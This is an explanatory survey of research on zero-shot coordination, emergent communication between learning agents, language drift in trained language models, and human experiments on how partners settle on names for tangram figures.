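Off-belief learning tries to prevent the feedback between Alice and Bob. In ordinary self-play, Bob interprets Alice's signals by how she has been behaving, and his interpretation then changes how she behaves. Off-belief learning fixes the interpretation in advance. It starts from a policy $\pi_0$, usually random play, and trains a new policy $\pi_1$ as follows:

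1. Take a point in a game and consider only what the player to move has seen.
2. Estimate how likely each possible hidden state would be if both players had followed $\pi_0$ up to this point. In Hanabi, the hidden state includes the player's own cards.
3. Draw one of these states and replace the real one with it.
4. Try an action from there, let both players continue with the current version of $\pi_1$, and record the reward.
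5. Make actions with higher average rewards more likely, and repeat.

The replacement in step 3 breaks the feedback. Even if Alice has in fact begun to light the bulb more often for cats, Bob trains on made-up states in which a lit bulb goes with a dog half the time. In symbols, the value of action $a$ to a player who has seen the history $\tau^i$ is

$$Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[R(s,a) + V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right].$$

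$\mathcal{B}_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ is the set of probabilities from step 2, $\tau$ is a full history of the game drawn from it, and $s$ is the state where that history ends. $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau')$ is the expected reward from the next point onwards. The new policy picks each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\lambda)$, where a small $\lambda$ concentrates play on the best actions.

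A turn-based game has only one such policy for a given $\pi_0$ and $\lambda$, so independent runs should converge to it. Hu and colleagues' level 1 Hanabi agents, which start from random play, averaged 20.92 out of 25 points in self-play. Players can therefore earn more than four fifths of the points without inferring anything from a hint beyond its literal content.

Level 2 repeats the procedure with level 1 in place of $\pi_0$. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner has been making sensible moves and sharing useful facts. If the partner passes up an action that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to take it. Level 3 interprets moves as if a level 2 agent had made them, and so on. Each level adds conventions, but separate runs add the same ones because they all start from random play and follow the same steps. Fukushima and colleagues measured reliance on conventions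 by a "convention gap", which rose steadily from 1.57 percentage points at level 1 to 21.68 at level 5 (*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, 2026).

Agents from separate runs of level 4 averaged 23.76 together, close to their 24.10 in self-play. But the method needs a simulator that can restart the game from made-up states, and each level requires its own training run. It also does less well in some other games. In nine-card Yōkai with perfect memory, level 4 agents averaged 4.5 in self-play and 2.8 with agents from separate runs, while other-play agents averaged 6.6 and 4.8.

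### Training with varied partners

Another approach is to train the agent with many kinds of partner. In fictitious co-play, researchers train a pool of self-play agents from different seeds, keep earlier and less skilled versions of each, and train a final agent to do well with all of them. If half the pool uses one bulb code in Cat and Dog and half uses the other, the final agent cannot benefit from the bulb and learns to remove the wall. This method does not need a list of symmetries, but it relies on the pool resembling the partners the agent will meet later.

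That assumption fails in the lever game, where a pool of self-play agents never includes one that pulls the 0.9 lever. While developing other-play, Hu and colleagues tried population training in Hanabi and got low cross-play scores. They later noted that population training was bound to fail in the lever game too.

Later methods try to make the pool more varied. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares several. One rewards partners for acting unpredictably, another mixes random moves into their play, a third generates new partners from a statistical model of existing ones, and a fourth varies the kitchen layout. Kang and colleagues argue that partners made this way tend to be either too alike or erratic without purpose.

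One training method gives each partner a state to avoid. The training program picks a state from earlier cooking games, such as a cook standing in a certain passage, and subtracts reward whenever the partner comes close to it. The partner must still deliver soup, so it learns a different but effective route. The main agent trains half the time with itself and half with these partners, and does not learn which states are blocked. The program gradually stops blocking states that a team needs, such as a cook picking up a plate.

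Kang and colleagues tested the methods in the original Overcooked. The table gives average self-play and cross-play scores for three of the kitchens.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play | Fictitious co-play | State blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 / 32 | 103 / 107 | 246 / 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 / 41 | 159 / 166 | 333 / 316 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 / 10 | 128 / 140 | 193 / 160 |

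Fictitious co-play closes the gap between self-play and cross-play scores partly by lowering self-play scores, while state blocking keeps both fairly high. When Kang and colleagues removed the blocked partners, the cross-play score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38. They tuned their own method separately for each environment but ran earlier methods largely as published, which may have favoured their method.

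It is less clear that state blocking resolves conflicts between conventions. Gessler and colleagues had already raised the cross-play score in Forced Coordination to 193 by varying only the starting states, without adding partners. A partner that takes an unusual route also leads the agent into unusual states, so the gains in Overcooked may come mainly from wider experience. A second test allows more conventions. Four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different one of four goals, which they can divide in 24 ways. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 990 with themselves and 77 with agents from other training seeds, compared with 987 and 236 for fictitious co-play and 982 and 957 for state blocking. But all four agents can see the whole grid, so an agent can watch where the others are heading and take the goal that remains. A cook who cannot see the recipe in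 OvercookedV2 has no comparable way to avoid a conflict, and Kang and colleagues did not test state blocking there.

### Keeping choices random during training

Entropy regularisation works on the feedback at its source. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and training algorithms often add a small bonus for it so that agents keep exploring. For a policy $\pi$ with possible actions $a$, the bonus is

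$$\alpha \left(-\sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi(a)\right),$$

which is greatest when all actions are equally likely. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much it counts. When Bob first stands to gain 0.4 points by answering "cat" to a lit bulb, a large enough bonus keeps his answers near fifty-fifty. Alice then gets no reward for her slight habit, and the code never takes hold.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a one-round game. Two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 points if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. Self-play agents settle on the first or second action, and average 0 when paired across many runs. With $\alpha$ somewhat above 1, agents from different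 runs all favoured the third, safe action.

Forkel and colleagues prove that in every cooperative game, training with a large enough $\alpha$ always leads to the same joint policy, whatever the starting point, and that this policy treats interchangeable options alike. Unlike other-play, the method does not need a list of the symmetries. The proof covers policies stored as a table with an entry for every situation, and training that follows the exact direction of improvement. It is therefore only a guide for Hanabi agents, which are neural networks that learn from noisy samples. An earlier version of the paper extended the proof to noisy training in steps, but they withdrew that part after finding a mistake.

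An agent with so much randomness plays badly, but its probabilities still rank the actions by value. Forkel and colleagues therefore have the agent always take its most likely action once training is over. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05 (0.08 for five players) and taking the most likely action in both cases gave these results in Hanabi, again with self-play first and cross-play second.

| Players | Low entropy | High entropy |
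|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 / 15.45 | 24.48 / 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 / 3.57 | 24.48 / 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 / 0.31 | 24.34 / 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 / 0.32 | 23.32 / 21.27 |

Adjusting one number in a standard algorithm thus improved agreement across seeds as much as methods built for that purpose. It was also faster, taking more than 40 hours for a two-player run on one graphics processor, compared with more than 240 for six levels of off-belief learning. Networks that could remember only their latest observation needed a much higher $\alpha$. Forkel and colleagues suggest that these agents depend on very specialised codes because they have to convey all the information for their partner in a single move.

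High-entropy training fails when good play requires a reliable partner. Forkel and colleagues varied the number of points deducted for removing the wall in Cat and Dog. When the deduction was 3 points, high-entropy agents found the best safe plan, which earns 7. When it was 8, the best safe plan still earned 2, but Alice ended the game for 1 point instead. During training, Bob answers partly at random and sometimes names the wrong animal even after seeing it, so letting him see it was not worth losing 8 points. In Yōkai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when $\alpha$ was so high that the agents could no longer play effectively.

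### Known and learned relabellings

Other-play removes codes that depend on arbitrary labels. Adding it to the self-play method of Hu and colleagues raised cross-play scores in Hanabi from 2.52 to 15.32. The simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly, but larger ones learned codes that survive relabelling. The worst partner in the group used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Hu and colleagues also trained agents to predict whether each of their cards was playable. This second task alone raised the cross-play score to 17.65, and combining it with other-play raised it to 22.07.

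The symmetries that Muglich and colleagues learn from successful self-play agents include more than reorderings of colours. They can also exchange a colour hint for a rank hint. In the Hanabi experiment, each of five agents trained its own six self-play policies and tried 64 random swaps of two actions. For each swap, it learned a matching relabelling of what the players see, and it kept the 11 relabellings that best preserved the score. Agents trained for partners relabelled in these ways averaged 21.64 across seeds, compared with 8.61 for agents trained with all 120 colour orderings and 4.02 for ordinary self-play agents.

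This method needs no prior knowledge of the game's symmetries, but it assumes that one-to-one swaps of actions and observations can represent the important differences between strategies. It also depends on which self-play agents it starts from. In the simple grounded coordination kitchen of OvercookedV2, cross-play rose only from 6.7 to 15.8, while self-play dropped from 162 to 28. The gap between the two scores shrank from about 155 to 12, mostly because the agents got worse at cooking with their own partners.

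### Watching what a partner looks at

The methods described so far remove unreliable conventions, but sometimes nothing useful remains. For example, two players who must pick the same one of five interchangeable cards can only guess. People can solve this by watching each other's eyes. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a similar signal. Each agent's network produces a map of the parts of the image it weights most heavily, and its partner receives that map one step later. Training also rewards each agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. This is combined with other-play so that the agents cannot settle on an arbitrary rule such as "always look left".

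In the card game, the agents had seven steps to exchange attention before each privately chose a card. Ordinary self-play agents matched every time with their own partners. In cross-play, where agents were paired across training seeds, they matched only at chance, as did other-play and high-entropy agents. Agents with joint attention matched in 87 percent of self-play games and 82 percent of cross-play games. Their cross-play matching fell to chance when Benintendi and colleagues removed any one of three parts of the method: the partner's map, the goal that ties attention to objects, or other-play.

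The advantage was smaller in OvercookedV2. In the simple demo cook kitchen, joint attention averaged 132 in cross-play, against 125 for the best high-entropy setting, 117 for other-play and 104 for ordinary self-play. The gap between joint attention and the high-entropy setting is smaller than the uncertainty in the high-entropy score. The cooks' fields of view overlapped in only about two thirds of the time steps, so the signal was often missing. Other-play had scored 47 in this kitchen in Gessler and colleagues' experiments. Benintendi and colleagues attribute its higher score in their own experiments to a change in what the agents see. Their cooks received a picture centred on themselves, whereas the earlier cooks saw their position on a fixed map and formed extra conventions about particular squares.

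Joint attention assumes that the partner also sends a map of its attention, which amounts to an extra channel of communication. Training also requires a program that detects the relevant objects, and a known list of symmetries for other-play. Benintendi and colleagues tested only AI partners. A human partner would need something like an eye tracker to supply the map.

### Partners that play like people

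Agents can agree with each other and still do badly with other partners. A training method that always produced robots that swerve left would have perfect inter-seed cross-play, but its robots would crash into every robot that swerves right. Chirra and colleagues tested for this problem in Hanabi with two kinds of outside partner. The AH2AC2 bots, which average 23.80 in self-play, come from the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, a benchmark whose developers trained them on more than 147,000 human games. The Will-Hanabi bot comes from the Hanabi community and follows the written conventions of a group of human players known as H-group. It averages 21.05 in self-play at the basic level that Chirra and colleagues chose.

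| Training method | With itself | Across seeds | With AH2AC2 bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| High entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-belief learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |

High entropy almost eliminated the gap across seeds but did not help with the bots trained on human games. The ordinary self-play agents scored slightly higher with those bots, though their results varied so much that the difference may be chance. The high-entropy agents' results hardly varied, as expected if every run had learned much the same way of playing. That way of playing comes from the game and the training algorithm, while human players developed theirs in other ways.

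Both versions of off-belief learning agree almost perfectly across seeds, but the lower-level version scored almost 5 points higher with the AH2AC2 bots. This may be because higher levels rely on more conventions and so have more ways to depart from human play, but the two versions also use different learning algorithms, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. Cui and colleagues found a similar split among older methods. Their other-play agents averaged 21.77 with each other, but 4.05 with an agent that hints by colour where they hint by rank, and 8.55 with a bot trained to copy moves from about 209,000 human games. Level 4 off-belief agents averaged 16.00 with the same bot.

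No method in the table uses information about how people play. Chirra and colleagues added some by having a language model turn a written description of the H-group conventions into a playing program. They then trained agents by high-entropy self-play with an added incentive to choose the program's moves. The best version scored 21.75 with the AH2AC2 bots and 21.97 with the Will-Hanabi bot. It still averaged 24.14 across seeds, so the human conventions barely lowered the agents' scores with each other. Ordinary training does not steer agents toward these conventions, because others score just as well.

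These bots make it easy to test agents over thousands of games, and a low score with them warns that an agent may also do badly with people. It is harder to infer how people would actually fare. The AH2AC2 bots learned from games between people, so their responses to strange hints from an AI partner are extrapolations. A person might notice after a few turns that the hints follow an unfamiliar rule and stop trusting them, or might become confused sooner than the bot. The Will-Hanabi bot represents only players who follow one set of written rules, and a person who had never read those rules might do badly with it too. Level 4 off-belief agents scored 19.70 with one kind of bot and 5.19 with the other, so results with "human-like" partners can depend on which humans the bots resemble.

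Direct tests with people are much smaller. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a published self-play agent, in random order and with no information about either. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all their lives in 45 percent of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 and lost all their lives in 85 percent. These averages include the points from lost games, so they would be lower under the scoring rule that Chirra and colleagues use. Two different people played each of the 20 decks, one with each agent, and the other-play agent did better on 15 decks. This is good evidence that the other-play agent was the better partner in a first game, but one game with each agent cannot show whether people would have learned the self-play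 agent's conventions with practice.

Kang and colleagues had 40 people play one-minute games of Overcooked with agents from their state-blocking method and its competitors, without telling them which was which. State blocking had the highest average score in all five kitchens. Its agents collided with their human partners least often per delivery, and participants rated the cooperation as smoother. State blocking also came first in every kitchen when the agents played with bots trained on human demonstrations, so in this game, at least, testing with bots picked out the method that worked best with people. Overcooked is a favourable case for such tests, because neither cook has to interpret a hint.

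## Simulations of agents that invent their own languages

In Hanabi and OvercookedV2, agents have to signal while also deciding which card to discard or who fetches a plate. To study signals alone, researchers use a simpler game that David Lewis described in *Convention*. A sender sees an object and sends a message made of symbols that mean nothing at the start. A receiver sees the message but not the object, and tries to pick the object from a set or reconstruct its features. Both players earn a reward if the receiver is right. In the neural version, both players are neural networks that learn over many thousands of rounds.

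Suppose there are two objects, a circle and a square, and two symbols, A and B. Two pairs of agents train separately and end up with opposite codes.

| | Message for a circle | Message for a square |
|---|---|---|
| **Pair 1** | A | B |
| **Pair 2** | B | A |

Each pair is right every time. But if the sender from pair 1 plays with the receiver from pair 2, they are wrong every time, because the sender sends A for a circle and the receiver answers "square". If training produces the two codes equally often, partners from different runs are right half the time, like the robots that swerve left or right. With $n$ objects and $n$ symbols there are $n!$ perfect codes, and if all are equally likely, partners from different runs are right $1/n$ of the time on average, the same as guessing. Unlike Alice in Cat and Dog, who could remove the wall instead of signalling, these players have no safe alternative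 to a code.

### How a sender and receiver adapt to each other

A pair can also settle on a code that works for the objects it has practised with but is hard to extend to others. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, explained this by splitting the pair's error into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = H(X \mid M) + \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\rho^*(\cdot \mid m)\,\|\,\rho(\cdot \mid m)\big)\right].$$

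$X$ is the object and $M$ is the message. The first term, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the object that would remain even if the receiver interpreted every message perfectly. The second term, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the receiver's interpretation $\rho$ is from the best possible one, $\rho^*$, which depends on how the sender uses each message. If the sender uses A for both circles and squares, the first term is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If the sender uses A only for circles and B only for squares, the first term is zero. If the receiver then gives the right answer a probability of 0.8, the co-adaptation loss is $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22.

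The receiver learns only from the second term, while the sender learns from both. The sender therefore learns to make its messages unambiguous and to favour messages that its particular receiver already interprets correctly.

To see where this goes wrong, Rita and colleagues used objects with six features, each with ten possible values, and trained pairs of agents on 4,000 of the million possible objects. The information loss fell almost to zero for both practised and unseen objects, so the senders' messages distinguished even objects they had never described. But the receivers overfitted to their senders, becoming worse at interpreting messages for unseen objects even as they improved on practised ones.

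An overfitted receiver also harms the sender's language. It can learn irregular messages as easily as regular ones for the objects in its training set, so training puts little pressure on the sender to become systematic. Rita and colleagues therefore replaced the receiver before every change to the sender. They trained each new receiver from scratch and stopped when it no longer improved on a separate set of objects.

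The researchers then compared the languages by freezing each sender and training a new receiver on its messages. The new receiver recovered 58 percent of the features of unseen objects when the sender had been trained in the usual way, and 95 percent when the sender's receivers had been repeatedly replaced during training. The languages of senders trained with changing receivers were also more systematic. Topographic similarity, the correlation between how much two objects differ and how much their messages differ, rose from 0.22 to 0.39. Replacing receivers takes a lot of computation, but standard methods against overfitting, applied to a single receiver, reached 87 percent recovery.

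This test measures whether a newcomer can learn a language, not whether a stranger already understands it. In the circle and square example, a new receiver could learn either code after a few rounds, even though the two original pairs cannot understand each other. Zero-shot coordination requires partners to understand each other without this practice.

### Why a larger population is not enough

Larger groups of people tend to develop more systematic languages in the laboratory, so researchers expected larger populations of agents to do the same. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained 1, 10 or 50 pairs of senders and receivers, re-pairing them at random at every step. The receiver had to pick the right photograph from 1,024. The table gives the percentage of correct choices on unseen photographs from a set of celebrity faces and from ImageNet,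 a general image collection.

| Population | Faces | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten runs | 89.0 | 96.1 |
| One pair, best of ten runs | 90.7 | 97.6 |
| 10 pairs | 91.1 | 95.8 |
| 50 pairs | 90.7 | 95.3 |
| 50 pairs with imitation | 92.8 | 96.7 |

It is fair to compare a population of ten pairs with the best of ten pairs trained separately, because both take about as much computing to train. Increasing the population size alone gave no consistent advantage. Results improved when senders periodically copied the messages of the most successful sender in a small sample. New receivers also learned more quickly to pick out photographs when their senders had been trained with imitation.

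These accuracy scores come from agents that had trained in the same population, so they measure how well agents handle new photographs but are weak evidence of how well they would communicate with new partners. Languages with similar scores can also differ greatly. Chaabouni and colleagues trained single pairs of agents on ImageNet, then tested them on the faces without further training. One pair scored 28 percent and another 68 percent, although their ImageNet scores differed by only 0.23 points.

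*Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (Michel, Rita and colleagues, 2023) explains why adding agents changes so little. If one sender uses A for a circle and B for a square, and another uses C and D for the same shapes, a receiver that trains with both can learn all four words. It then answers every message correctly, so neither sender has a reason to change.

If every receiver trains with every sender, all the receivers learn to interpret the same mixture of languages. The senders' training goal then has the same mathematical form for 50 pairs as for one. Senders conflict only if they use the same message for different objects, which is easy to avoid when there are plenty of possible messages. In the experiments of Chaabouni and colleagues, each message had ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, which allows about ten trillion messages for about 1.4 million images.

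Michel and colleagues tested this with 20 agents arranged in a ring. Each agent had a sender and a receiver, and trained only with itself and its immediate neighbours. The researchers compared the usual training with a method they called partitioning, in which each receiver learns only from the messages of its own agent's sender. A sender still earns rewards when neighbouring receivers understand it, but those receivers no longer learn its language, so it has to adopt words they already know. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

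| | Training partners | New partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Photographs, usual training** | 97.1 | 5.4 |
| **Photographs, partitioned** | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| **Objects with four features, usual training** | 99.9 | 7.8 |
| **Objects with four features, partitioned** | 99.8 | 40.4 |

With the usual training, an agent's success with photographs dropped almost to zero when its partner was only two places away. With partitioning, even the most distant partners understood each other about 95 percent of the time. These partners had never met, but a chain of shared neighbours connected them, which made communication easier than it would be between agents from separate training runs. Larger groups also developed more systematic languages for the simpler objects, but only with partitioning.

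People can say words they have learned by listening. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, gave their agents the same ability by using one network for both speaking and listening. They measured how far a language was shared by the chance that two agents would use the same symbol for the same scene. In groups of ten that talked about colours, agents with fixed roles succeeded in 97 percent of rounds but chose the same symbol only 6 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 76 percent when agents switched roles, and to 93 percent when listeners also practised producing the symbols they had just heard.

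With role switching and imitation, agreement hardly depended on population size. In a game with everyday photographs, it was 91 percent among 10 agents and 92 percent among 1,000. Newcomers also learned faster when the group shared a language. A new receiver needed about 10,000 rounds to understand a group that had trained without imitation, but fewer than 5,000 for a group that had trained with strong imitation. However, the agents used only single symbols, so these experiments did not test grammar.

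Other studies broadly agree, with some exceptions. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), where agents communicate while foraging together, the similarity of their languages rose sharply as group size went from two to three, then levelled off in larger groups. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022), also by Rita and colleagues, found that larger populations had no consistent advantage when agents were identical, but did when agents learned at different speeds. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (Galke and Raviv, 2024) reviews the conflicting results, including an earlier study by Olivier Tieleman and colleagues in which larger populations had an advantage.

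Groups that already have different codes can sometimes merge them. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, let two such communities play together. The communities ended up sharing either the majority's code or something between the two originals. Both sides needed further training to do this, which agents do not get in a zero-shot meeting.

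### When agents start with human language

An obvious way to avoid private codes is to teach agents a human language first. But if they then train only for success at a task, their language may change again, a process called language drift. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, distinguish three forms of it:

- **Structural drift** changes the grammar. "Is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?"
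- **Semantic drift** changes what words mean. In one experiment, "an old teaching" came to mean an old man.
- **Functional drift** separates words from actions. An agent agrees to one trade and then makes another.

The cause is the same as with the invented codes. If a sender starts to use "teaching" for "man" and its receiver learns to interpret it that way, the pair still earns its reward, but other English speakers will misunderstand them.

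In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured this with two translation programs. The first translated French captions into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both learned from human translations before training together. During the joint training, the first program's reward depended on the probability the second assigned to the correct German caption, and not on whether the text passed between them was good English.

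Lee and colleagues scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation (higher is better). They also tried adding rewards for fluent English and for English that matched the photograph.

| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the joint training | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second program learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn from the task alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
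| Added reward for fluency | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Added rewards for fluency and for matching the photograph | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Task training improved the German by about 8 points, while the English lost more than half its score. The second program gained about 6 of those 8 points while the first stayed fixed, so most of the improvement did not require drift. The added rewards improved both languages, so in this case there was no trade-off between good English and success at the task.

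A reward for fluency does not by itself make agents use words with their usual meanings. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an agent has to tell its partner about two elephants and a lion. It could send the fluent sentence "democracy is a political system", and the partner would still understand if it had learned what the sentence stood for. The photographs help because they connect the words to something outside the two agents.

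Another remedy is to keep training the agents on human examples. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (2020), by Ryan Lowe and colleagues, studied how to combine this training with self-play. Lu and colleagues noted that how well the combination works depends heavily on the quality of the examples, which may be few or only loosely related to the task.

Their alternative, seeded iterated learning, generates new examples as it goes:

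1. Copy the current agent, the student, to make a teacher.
2. Train the teacher briefly on the task with a partner.
3. Have the teacher produce messages for many situations.
4. Train the student to imitate those messages, but only for a limited number of steps.
5. Train the student's partner to understand it, and repeat from step 1.

The short imitation phase favours regular patterns because a student with limited practice learns them more easily than a collection of exceptions. Lu and colleagues tested the method in a signalling game with 3,125 objects and a ready-made language that the agents had learned imperfectly. The method preserved the language better than ordinary task training or continued practice on the original examples, and led to more successful communication. It had similar advantages in a French, English and German translation game.

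In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), the same group reported that agents that kept practising on human examples could collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning led agents to assign lower probability to human text. The group combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

### From small games to language models

Agents in signalling games start without a language and can earn rewards only by communicating with each other. Large language models first learn from vast amounts of human text, so two models from different companies can usually communicate in English at once. Small simulations can show that agents may communicate almost perfectly with their training partners yet barely understand strangers. They also let researchers change one part of the training at a time to find the cause. But researchers can't use them to predict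 how much a deployed model's language will drift, because that depends on what else its training rewards and how long the training lasts.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, looked directly for drift in language models trained with a common method that rewards a model only when its final answer is correct. The model usually writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this text can change freely as long as the answers stay right. For example, one model wrote about the cost of a dog when calculating the cost of grooming the dog.

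Sullivan and Koller used rewards to train three small models on school mathematics problems, five times each from different random seeds. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate written solutions. Other language models then read part of each solution, without seeing the problem, and guessed the answer it would reach. For two of the models, Llama and Gemma, reward training made the reasoning harder to follow than imitation did, even among versions with similar accuracy. The separate runs of each model were also worse at following one another's reasoning, much like agents from separate runs of a signalling game.

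The third model, Qwen, showed almost no such difference. It could already solve many of the problems, and it improved mostly by learning to stop after giving an answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. This is plausible, but three models and one set of problems are little evidence for it. The models were also tiny by current standards, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The models trained by imitation all learned from the same written solutions, which by itself would make it easier for them to follow one another's solutions.

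Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This does not show that capable models must become unreadable, because their definition of drift covers the answers as well as the reasoning. A model that writes ordinary English can count as drifting if it gives correct answers more often than people do. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found that a penalty for mixing languages improved readability but lowered performance, whereas Lee and colleagues found that rewarding fluent English improved translation. Whether keeping language readable lowers performance seems to depend on the task and the training.

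There is less evidence on teams of language models. *SCARCE* (2026) followed agents that negotiated with each other during long coding projects. Their behaviour changed visibly over repeated runs, but the wording of their private reasoning stayed much the same. The share of new vocabulary fell from about 50 to 12 percent, and two models used more and more institutional language. These measures count words and short phrases, so they would miss a familiar word that had gained a new meaning.

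People and language models can also build a new language together. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, compared 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs of language models and 15 mixed pairs. The study used 27 objects, one for each combination of three shapes, three colours and three quantities. Participants first learned random nonsense words, such as "pikuku", for 15 of these objects. They then took turns naming an object for their partner, who had to pick it out from three others. They were free to change the words.

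The model was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Its prompt contained a list of words and meanings that changed as it produced new words, and it had no further training during the experiment. The people had to rely on memory. Kouwenhoven and colleagues told all of the people that their partner was human, and 9 of the 15 people in mixed pairs believed it.

Pairs of people improved from 52 percent correct in the first round to 80 percent in the fourth. Pairs of models coordinated in the first round but did not improve after that. Mixed pairs averaged 66 percent, above the 25 percent expected from guessing, but finished behind the other two groups.

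The languages of model pairs also had longer words than those of human pairs, and more often used one word for several objects. Only 62 percent of the labels from model pairs were unique, compared with 84 percent for human pairs. The languages of mixed pairs resembled those of people more closely in both respects. Kouwenhoven (2025) concludes in *Collaborative meaning-making* that the model was the more flexible partner. Memory may also explain part of the result, since a model with the whole vocabulary in its prompt can use almost any language, while a person needs one that is easy to remember.

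Smaller models had more trouble, and the weakest could not communicate reliably above chance, so the results may not hold for other models or prompts. The pairs also stayed together throughout, so the results don't show whether a person who had built a language with one model could use it with another model or another person.

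## Laboratory experiments on how two people settle on names

People who talk to each other usually share a language, so they rarely need new words like "pikuku". More often they meet an object that their language could describe in many ways, and they have to settle on one. Psychologists use the matching task to study how they do this. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) tested eight pairs of Stanford students, with a screen between the partners, and gave each student the same 12 tangram figures on cards. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order. The other, the matcher, had to put the second set in the same order by talking with the director. Each pair did this six times with the same figures in new orders, which took about 25 minutes. Matchers misplaced only 2 percent of the cards.

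### From a long description to a short name

One director described a single figure as follows.

| Round | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

In round 1, the director described what the figure looked like, and so proposed a way of seeing it. He could not yet call it "the ice skater", because the matcher had no reason to see it that way. All eight directors began with descriptions like this. In a pilot test with pictures of common animals, though, many directors said "the zebra" or "the bear" straight away, since both partners already knew those names.

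Speakers often hedge their first proposals, marking them as tentative. Directors added "sort of" or a similar phrase to 42 percent of descriptions that compared a figure to a person or thing, but to only 4 percent of those that listed its geometric parts. A matcher would probably disagree more often about whether a figure looks like a skater than about whether it contains a diamond.

In round 2, the director uses "the" to treat the skater as something both partners now recognise, but still uses a rising tone to ask the matcher whether the description will do. The director drops the questioning tone by round 3 and the mention of the arms by round 4. By saying "okay" in each round, the matcher accepts the description and confirms that she has placed the card. She can also accept it by letting the director move on.

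This director needed only one turn per round for the skater, but early rounds usually took more discussion. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) give the example of a figure that seemed to be climbing stairs. The pair used 54 words and six turns to identify it at first, 11 words later on, and only four words and two turns by the sixth round.

When a first description fell short, the partners repaired it in several ways:

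- **The director corrected himself.** Directors did this 85 times in round 1 and six times in round 6.
- **One of them added detail.** A matcher who heard "the rabbit" answered with a drawn-out "uh", and the director added that it was asleep with its ears pointing down. Another matcher, told about a man holding a book, asked whether he was standing up.
- **The matcher replaced the description.** One director saw a person carrying something like an upside-down hat. The matcher asked if he meant the guy pointing to the left. He agreed, and used her description in the next round.

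A pair could also return to a description after accepting it. One director described a figure as a person standing on one leg with a tail, and the matcher said okay. The director then added that it looked like an ice skater, and called it that in every later round.

The table shows how this work declined. The last five rows give the percentage of card placements in which each event occurred.

| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
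|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | about 1 |
| One description, accepted at once | 18 | 84 |
| Matcher asked for more detail | 36 | 3 |
| Matcher asked the director to confirm an added detail | 37 | 2 |
| Matcher offered a different description | 10 | 0 |
| Further discussion after acceptance | 35 | 5 |

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs attribute the pattern to partners trying to keep their joint effort low. It is often quicker for a director to offer a rough description and let the matcher say what is missing than to work out a perfect one. A single idea such as "ballerina" is also easier to agree on than a description of a person with one leg sticking out behind. By round 6, 77 percent of references described only what a figure resembled and did not mention its geometric parts.

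One pair never agreed on what the figure on a card looked like and called it "your monk and my machine-gun". Both knew which card this meant, so they could coordinate without seeing the same thing in it.

Part of the drop in word count also had little to do with naming. The counts include phrases such as "the fourth one is", which pairs need less often once they have a routine for going through the cards. Dominique Knutsen and colleagues later found that such talk about procedure made up almost 30 percent of speech in a similar task.

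### What the listener contributes

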